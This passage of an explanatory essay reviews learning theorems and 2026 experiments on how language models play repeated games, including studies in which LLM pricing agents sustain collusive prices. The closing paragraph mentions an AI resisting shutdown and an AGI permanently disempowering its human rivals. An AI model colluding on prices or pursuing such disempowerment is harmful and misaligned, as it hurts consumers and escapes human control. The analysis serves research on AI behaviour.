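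The loss vanishes only if the agent's beliefs settle on the right hypothesis, or on others that call for the same response. Kang assumes that the agent considers a finite set of strategies the opponent might be using, that the true strategy is in the set, and that play eventually rules out any alternative that calls for a different response. The agent must also carry out the plan it has selected. Under these conditions its choices become approximately optimal, and an argument like Kalai and Lehrer's then shows that play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

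The assumption that the menu contains the opponent's true strategy runs into Nachbar's problem. If the opponent is also a language model that draws hypotheses at random and responds to them, its true strategy includes that whole procedure, which is missing from a menu of simple rules such as "always defect" or "retaliate for three rounds". The agents might still learn well in practice, especially if their beliefs settle quickly, but the theorem does not cover agents whose menus leave out each other's way of learning.

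Kang's theorem concludes that, with probability 1, there is some round after which the expected course of play is always close to that of some approximate equilibrium of the remaining repeated game. This is also weaker than the claim that language models will play the Nash equilibrium. Kang's measure of closeness halves the weight on differences in play with each further round, so it depends mostly on the near future. The approximate equilibrium that play resembles may change from round to round, and the theorem does not establish how long convergence takes or which equilibrium the agents will approach. By the folk theorem, a repeated prisoner's dilemma between patient players has equilibria ranging from full cooperation to permanent defection, and all are consistent with Kang's result.

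Kang extends the theorem to agents that do not know their payoffs in advance and see only their own noisy rewards. Another result covers agents that look only one move ahead. If every agent predicts the others' next move, responds as if that prediction were certain, and learns to predict accurately, play reaches an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection.

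### Kang's experiments

Kang tested these ideas with Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, by having two copies play each other. There were five games:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −5;
- battle of the sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes;
- a game in which two firms decide when to offer promotions;
- a game in which one player can help another, who can work or shirk;
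- a game in which a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it.

Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of another round after the 200th and after each later one. Kang ran every combination of game and method 20 times and measured play in rounds 190 to 200.

The copies used one of three decision rules. Under the direct rule, the model chose an action with its usual reasoning switched off. Under the predict-then-act rule, it predicted the opponent's next move and then chose an action. Under the sampling rule, it picked a likely strategy for the opponent from a menu, and a separate procedure simulated several replies and selected the one with the highest payoff.

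In the first experiment, Kang counted how often the players' actions fitted either an equilibrium of the single-round game or a chosen cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. In the second, Kang described a particular cooperative pattern in the prompt, told each agent to expect the other to follow it, and counted only actions that fitted it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pattern was to cooperate, but defect for three rounds after being exploited. Against an opponent who follows this rule, a player who always defects gets 5 once every four rounds and 0 in the others, an average of 1.25, while a player who cooperates gets 3 every round. In the third experiment, Kang repeated both measurements without telling the agents their payoffs.

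| Share of actions that fitted | Direct | Predict, then act | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any counted equilibrium, payoffs known** | 0% in the quality game, 100% in the others | 100% | 100% |
| **The described pattern, payoffs known** | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| **Any counted equilibrium, payoffs unknown** | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| **The described pattern, payoffs unknown** | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

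The high scores for "any equilibrium" are weak evidence, because the test is easy to pass. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count, so a pair fails only when one player cooperates and the other defects. Two agents that cooperated unconditionally would get a perfect score without playing equilibrium strategies, since either could gain by defecting.

The difference is much clearer in the second experiment. All three rules had the same description of the cooperative pattern, but only the sampling rule led agents to follow it. This fits Kang's prediction that agents who look one move ahead will not sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. It does not show that the model would work out those rewards on its own, since the separate procedure ran the simulation and chose the reply.

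The experiment also doesn't explain how agents select an equilibrium, because the prompt told them which one to expect. Kang presents the result as a test of whether agents can carry out a cooperative plan once they have favourable beliefs. Two copies of one model with the same menu and prompt are also unusually well placed to understand each other. Agents from different developers, with different menus and no shared description of how to cooperate, would be a harder test.

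### Learning without a model of the opponent

Agents can also learn without forming beliefs about whole strategies. In fictitious play, an old model of learning, each player assumes that the other draws its action from a fixed distribution, and responds to how often the other has chosen each action so far. In matching pennies, these frequencies approach the equilibrium ones. But Nachbar notes that play in some other games cycles in ways that are obvious to an outside observer but that the players never notice. In the game of choosing the same side, for example, two players with unlucky starting beliefs can keep switching sides at the same time and never match. Each player chooses each side half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but both get 0 instead of the equilibrium's expected payoff of 1/2.

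No-regret learning rules out this kind of failure. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, given the moves the others made. A no-regret algorithm ensures that average regret per round falls to zero or below, whatever the other players do. The two players who never match each have a regret of 1/2 per round, since always showing heads would have matched half the time.

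When all players use no-regret algorithms, the frequencies with which they play each combination of actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions. If a mediator drew a combination from it and told each player its action, no player could expect to gain by committing in advance to a fixed action instead of following the mediator. In a correlated equilibrium, no player could expect to gain by disobeying even after hearing its own instruction. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

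Rock, paper, scissors shows how much larger the coarse set can be. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A mediator picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability and tells both players to choose it. The players always tie, so each gets 0. A player who instead committed to any one move would win, lose and tie equally often, and would also average 0. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to choose rock knows that the other will choose rock too, and could win with paper. It is not a Nash equilibrium either, because the players would then randomise independently and tie in only a third of rounds.

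The guarantee for no-regret learning applies more broadly than Kang's theorem, since it requires neither a grain of truth nor any restriction on the game. But it is weaker, because it concerns average play over all rounds and allows patterns that an observant player could exploit. The definition of regret also leaves out how the other player would have reacted to different moves. Two agents that cooperate in every round of the prisoner's dilemma by playing tit-for-tat each have a regret of 2 per round, because defecting against the same sequence of cooperative moves would have scored 5 instead of 3. No-regret learners in this game must therefore end up defecting in almost every round, even if they are patient enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

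## Equilibrium predictions compared with the play of language models

A theorem about learning applies only to agents that meet its assumptions. Researchers can also have language models play a game with known payoffs and compare their play with the game's equilibria. In experiments published in 2026, some models played close to equilibrium and others stayed far from it in the same game.

### How to test a prediction

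The researcher fixes the payoffs, works out the equilibria, and has the models play many times. One test compares how often the models choose each action with the equilibrium probabilities. Another measures how much a player could have gained by changing strategy alone. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) gives the formula for player i's gain as

εᵢ(x) = max_z uᵢ(z, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x),

where x is the combination of strategies the players used and z is any strategy open to player i. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's gain is zero. Suppose two models in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 each cooperate 70% of the time. Each expects 2.61 and could expect 3.8 by always defecting, so the gain is 1.19.

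Comparing only frequencies can miss a large gain available to a player who changes strategy, as in the earlier example of two players who each showed heads half the time but never matched. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports play that matched equilibrium frequencies but remained exploitable from round to round.

Both tests assume that the players want the payoffs in the table. Experimenters can pay people according to their results, but they can only instruct a language model to maximise its points, and training may have given it other aims, such as being fair. If a model cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, it may therefore have made a mistake, or the table may have the wrong payoffs, as with the students in the traveler's dilemma. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) describes the prisoner's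 dilemma as a choice between a "project green" and a "project blue", so that neither option sounds more cooperative, and quizzes the models on the rules. These precautions help rule out misunderstanding but don't reveal what a model values.

### Quantal response equilibrium

People make mistakes, and they tend to make costly ones less often than cheap ones. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built this into a solution concept, quantal response equilibrium, in 1995. In its usual form, player i chooses action a with probability

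σᵢ(a) = exp(β vᵢ(a)) / Σ_b exp(β vᵢ(b)),

where vᵢ(a) is the expected payoff of action a given the other players' probabilities, and the sum is over all of player i's actions. The equation must hold for every player at once. The number β measures how strongly payoffs influence choices. If β is 0, players choose at random, and as β grows, the prediction approaches a Nash equilibrium.

The difference is clear in a version of matching pennies in which the row player gets a larger prize for matching on heads:

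| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the row player shows heads half the time and the column player shows heads 20% of the time. The row player's larger prize therefore changes only the column player's behaviour. In the quantal response equilibrium with β = 1, the row player shows heads about 72% of the time and the column player about 39%. With β = 5, the figures are 63% and 22%.

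*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, October 2026) compares several solution concepts in twelve two-player games with two actions per player. It uses human results that Selten and Chmura published in 2008 and adds 201,600 one-shot decisions by six OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a mini version of each. The prompts contained the payoffs but no history or information about who the other player was.

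In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by disobeying a mediator's instruction. The new concept in the paper's title allows a small gain from disobeying each instruction, with the size of the gain fitted to the data, and selects the most random distribution that meets these conditions.

Zhao and colleagues measured the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed and predicted play, which is zero for a perfect fit. If someone predicts that a coin is fair, the divergence is about 0.08 when it lands heads 70% of the time and about 0.24 when it lands heads 83% of the time. The table shows the average divergences.

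| Players | Nash | Quantal response | Correlated quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two humans** | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| **Two AI models** | not reported | 0.243 | 0.235 |
| **Human and AI model (constructed)** | not reported | 0.089 | 0.100 |

Nash equilibrium fitted human play much worse than the alternatives did. Its average fit to AI play is probably no better than 0.243, because the quantal response model could be fitted with an infinite β, which generally gives the Nash prediction. The alternatives didn't describe AI play well either, since the quantal response figure for AI models is 26 times the figure for humans.

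The results are weak evidence that the new concept is the best of the three. It has four adjustable numbers, although three are enough to describe the frequencies of the four outcomes in a game with two players and two actions each. Quantal response equilibrium has one adjustable number, and Nash equilibrium has none. Zhao and colleagues fitted and scored the concepts on the same data, so the scores don't show which would best predict play in a new game. The models also had no shared signal they could use to coordinate, so the new concept's slight advantage on AI play may come from its flexibility.

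Zhao and colleagues constructed the human–AI results without having humans play against AI models. They multiplied frequencies from separately recorded human and AI play, as if the two sides had chosen independently. Quantal response equilibrium also assumes independence, which gives it an advantage in predicting these results. The humans had also spent 200 rounds adapting to other humans, while the models made single decisions. The results may therefore differ from what would happen if people and models played each other.

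Nash equilibrium predicted some AI play well. In a game with three actions per player and one pure equilibrium, pairs drawn from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini played that equilibrium 98–99% of the time.

### Repeated games

Early experiments on repeated games used models that are now several generations old. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models in ten-round games. An earlier version (2023) covered GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

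In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 0. Both players knew there would be ten rounds, so the only equilibrium outcome was defection in all of them. GPT-4 started by cooperating. If its opponent defected once, it defected for the rest of the game, even when the opponent cooperated in every later round. Akata and colleagues note that constant defection is the equilibrium policy here. But GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round, which suggests that it was not reasoning backwards from the end.

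GPT-4 did worse in battle of the sexes. In this game, players who chose the same option got 10 and 7, with the 10 going to the player who preferred that option, and players who chose differently got nothing. Against an opponent that alternated between the options, GPT-4 always chose its own favourite and averaged 5 per round. It could have averaged 8.5 by alternating too. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the opponent's next move, it was right from the fifth round on. It therefore had correct beliefs but did not choose a best response to them. It began to alternate when it had to predict the opponent's move before each choice, a procedure that Kang later tested as the predict-then-act rule. In an experiment with 195 people, this procedure also helped GPT-4 and its human partners coordinate.

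Newer models vary much more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games in April 2026. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The standard version had payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds.

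GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, which is close to the equilibrium. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and still did so 57% of the time in the tenth, when the other player could no longer reward or punish it. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not reason backwards from the last round.

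The model closest to the equilibrium did not necessarily play best. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. A player who always cooperates gets 30, and one who defects only in the last round gets 32. Always defecting is a best response to an opponent who always defects, but many of the fixed strategies in Affonso's experiments did not always defect.

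The gap in cooperation rates partly reflects differences in opponents. GPT-5 Nano and 15 other models played against each other as well as against fixed strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. But opponents don't explain the whole gap. When the other player had just cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%. When the other player had just defected, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 4.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1%.

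Models came closer to equilibrium in competitive games. They approximated the equilibrium mixture in matching pennies and bid roughly what an item was worth to them in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

Even copies of the same model can fail to reach a good equilibrium. In a weakest-link game, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest contribution in the group, so there are usually several equilibria, and some give everyone a higher payoff than others do. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that copies of Claude Opus 4.6 got 5.00 every time in such a game, while copies of Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.44 and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62.

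Repeated-game theory implies that cooperation is easier when players expect to meet again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in people, who cooperated more with a fixed partner than with changing ones. The five small open models in the study, taken together, cooperated slightly less with a fixed partner. In tests of four other models, *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) found that repetition did not systematically increase cooperation. High cooperation among such models is therefore weak evidence that the prospect of future rewards sustains it.

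### Simulated humans and simulated AI agents

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, March 2026) simulated play between humans and AI agents. The simulated AI agents maximised expected payoff, and the simulated humans followed prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, care more about losses than about equal gains, and give too much weight to small probabilities. The simulations weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

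Such preferences can leave a game without a Nash equilibrium. A player may like two actions equally but prefer either one to any mixture of them. The set of best responses is then not convex, so Nash's proof does not apply.

The AI agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation by trial and error. Some simulated humans learned in a similar way, while others knew the payoffs from the start. Every pairing played seven games for 50,000 steps, with either no memory or memory of the last two rounds.

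Most pairs settled into a stable pattern, but the pattern was not always an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, nearly all pairs ended in mutual defection. In the assurance game, most pairs cooperated, though two AI agents without memory settled on mutual defection. In battle of the sexes without memory, learning humans usually gave in to the AI agent but still chose their own favourite about 10% of the time, which earned them nothing. Neither type of player had a consistent advantage across the games.

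In chicken, the only mixed equilibrium has each player yield 90% of the time. Some pairs with memory yielded about 80% or 60% of the time. If the players had chosen independently, yielding 80% of the time would have given each an average payoff of −0.4, because each player loses 10 in a crash. Their average payoffs were close to zero in most settings, which suggests they used their memory to avoid crashing.

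When the humans who knew the payoffs played chicken against each other, neither ever yielded, so both got −10 in every round. Each agent assumed that the other would see its choice and respond to it, so each expected the other to yield. Prospect theory isn't the cause, because agents that maximised expected payoff on the same assumption would not have yielded either.

Two of the games were meant to show how prospect theory disrupts equilibrium, but the evidence from both is doubtful. For the version of matching pennies with a prize of 4, Waldner and colleagues list the Nash equilibrium with the two players' probabilities swapped. Some of the pairs with memory settled almost exactly at the correct equilibrium. In the other game, the row player has a dominant strategy under the printed payoffs, and there is an ordinary equilibrium in pure strategies, yet Waldner and colleagues interpret the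 agents' use of pure strategies as a sign that no equilibrium exists.

### Algorithmic pricing

High prices alone do not show that sellers are in a collusive equilibrium, in which the threat of a price war deters undercutting. The sellers may instead be making mistakes. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how rivals would respond to a price cut, and a price cut may never happen in normal play.

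Emilio Calvano and colleagues devised a test of this in 2020. They had two Q-learning agents set prices in a simulated market until both charged well above the Nash price of the single-period game. They then forced one agent to undercut the other for one period. The other agent also cut its price, and both prices later returned to their earlier level. The forced cut was unprofitable overall, and Calvano and colleagues interpreted the response as a learned punishment. Other researchers have adopted similar tests. For example, *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) looks for the same pattern of punishment and forgiveness in electricity bids.

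*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents. The average price was about 1.78, compared with a Nash price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. The forced price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as in the original study, but this checks only one deviation. The best possible deviation against each agent's fixed strategy would have raised profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one of the pairs, at least one agent could have gained by deviating, so the strategies were not an equilibrium.

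The apparent punishment was also not specific to undercutting, because an agent's partner usually cut its price even when the researchers forced the agent to raise its own. Agents kept prices about 67% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price with their original partners, but only 13% of the way with partners from other training runs.

Sara Fish and colleagues found that language-model agents can also keep prices above the competitive level. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they examined whether the models reasoned about price wars and responded to competitors' past prices. But a firm that cares only about current profit will also follow part of a rival's price cut. Tran and Yu calculate in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) that such a firm would follow 29–44% of the cut in this kind of market.

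Tran and Yu adapted the forced-deviation test to language models. They copied a running market, forced a price cut in one copy, and used the same random seeds in both, so that any later difference came almost entirely from the cut. Of nine pricing agents that they prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, by matching them in full, but only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices.

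Another test was whether prices depended on the unit of currency. Multiplying every amount of money by ten doesn't change the equilibria, except for the units. Yet relative to the benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's prices fell from well above the monopoly level to about that level, so its high prices came from how it handled numbers rather than from an equilibrium.

Training experiments with a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, showed that identical profits can have different causes. The model kept prices high but did not respond to cuts after training against a rival that copied its last price. It learned to match cuts after training against a rival that undercut it. Tran and Yu paired each version with a copy of itself, and both pairs earned nearly the full cartel profit. In the pair that ignored cuts, either agent could have gained by undercutting, so the high prices were not an equilibrium. In the pair that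 matched cuts, a 10% cut lost money in four of nine training runs.

Instructions can also change prices substantially. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that similar, patient language-model agents sustain high prices, and that differences between the agents weaken this effect. Agents instructed to avoid collusion set prices below the single-period Nash price, almost at cost. These prices are not an equilibrium of the single-period game either, because a firm could earn more by raising its price.

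### Games without a payoff table

These experiments can refute a claim that all capable agents will play a certain way. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, for example, behave very differently in the same prisoner's dilemma.

Predicting what more capable models will do is much harder. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models did not follow the OpenAI trend, since GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. If training choices cause these differences, as Affonso suggests, a forecast based on capability alone could be wrong in either direction.

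A model's play in textbook games may also be a poor guide to its play in unfamiliar ones. Its training data probably includes many solutions to the prisoner's dilemma, and it may recognise the game even when it is renamed. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by generating a new payoff table for each training step. But the model still receives a complete table, which an agent negotiating a contract or deciding whether to resist shutdown would not have.

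Outside the laboratory, an analyst would have to infer the payoffs from behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit different payoffs. Claude's cooperation in the last round, for example, is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma played badly or an assurance game played well. The two explanations lead to different predictions if the temptation to defect becomes much larger. In a conflict like the one Salib and Goldstein describe, that temptation is the gain from permanently disempowering the other side. No experiment described here gave a model that option, so none can show whether an AGI would prefer such an attack to peace.
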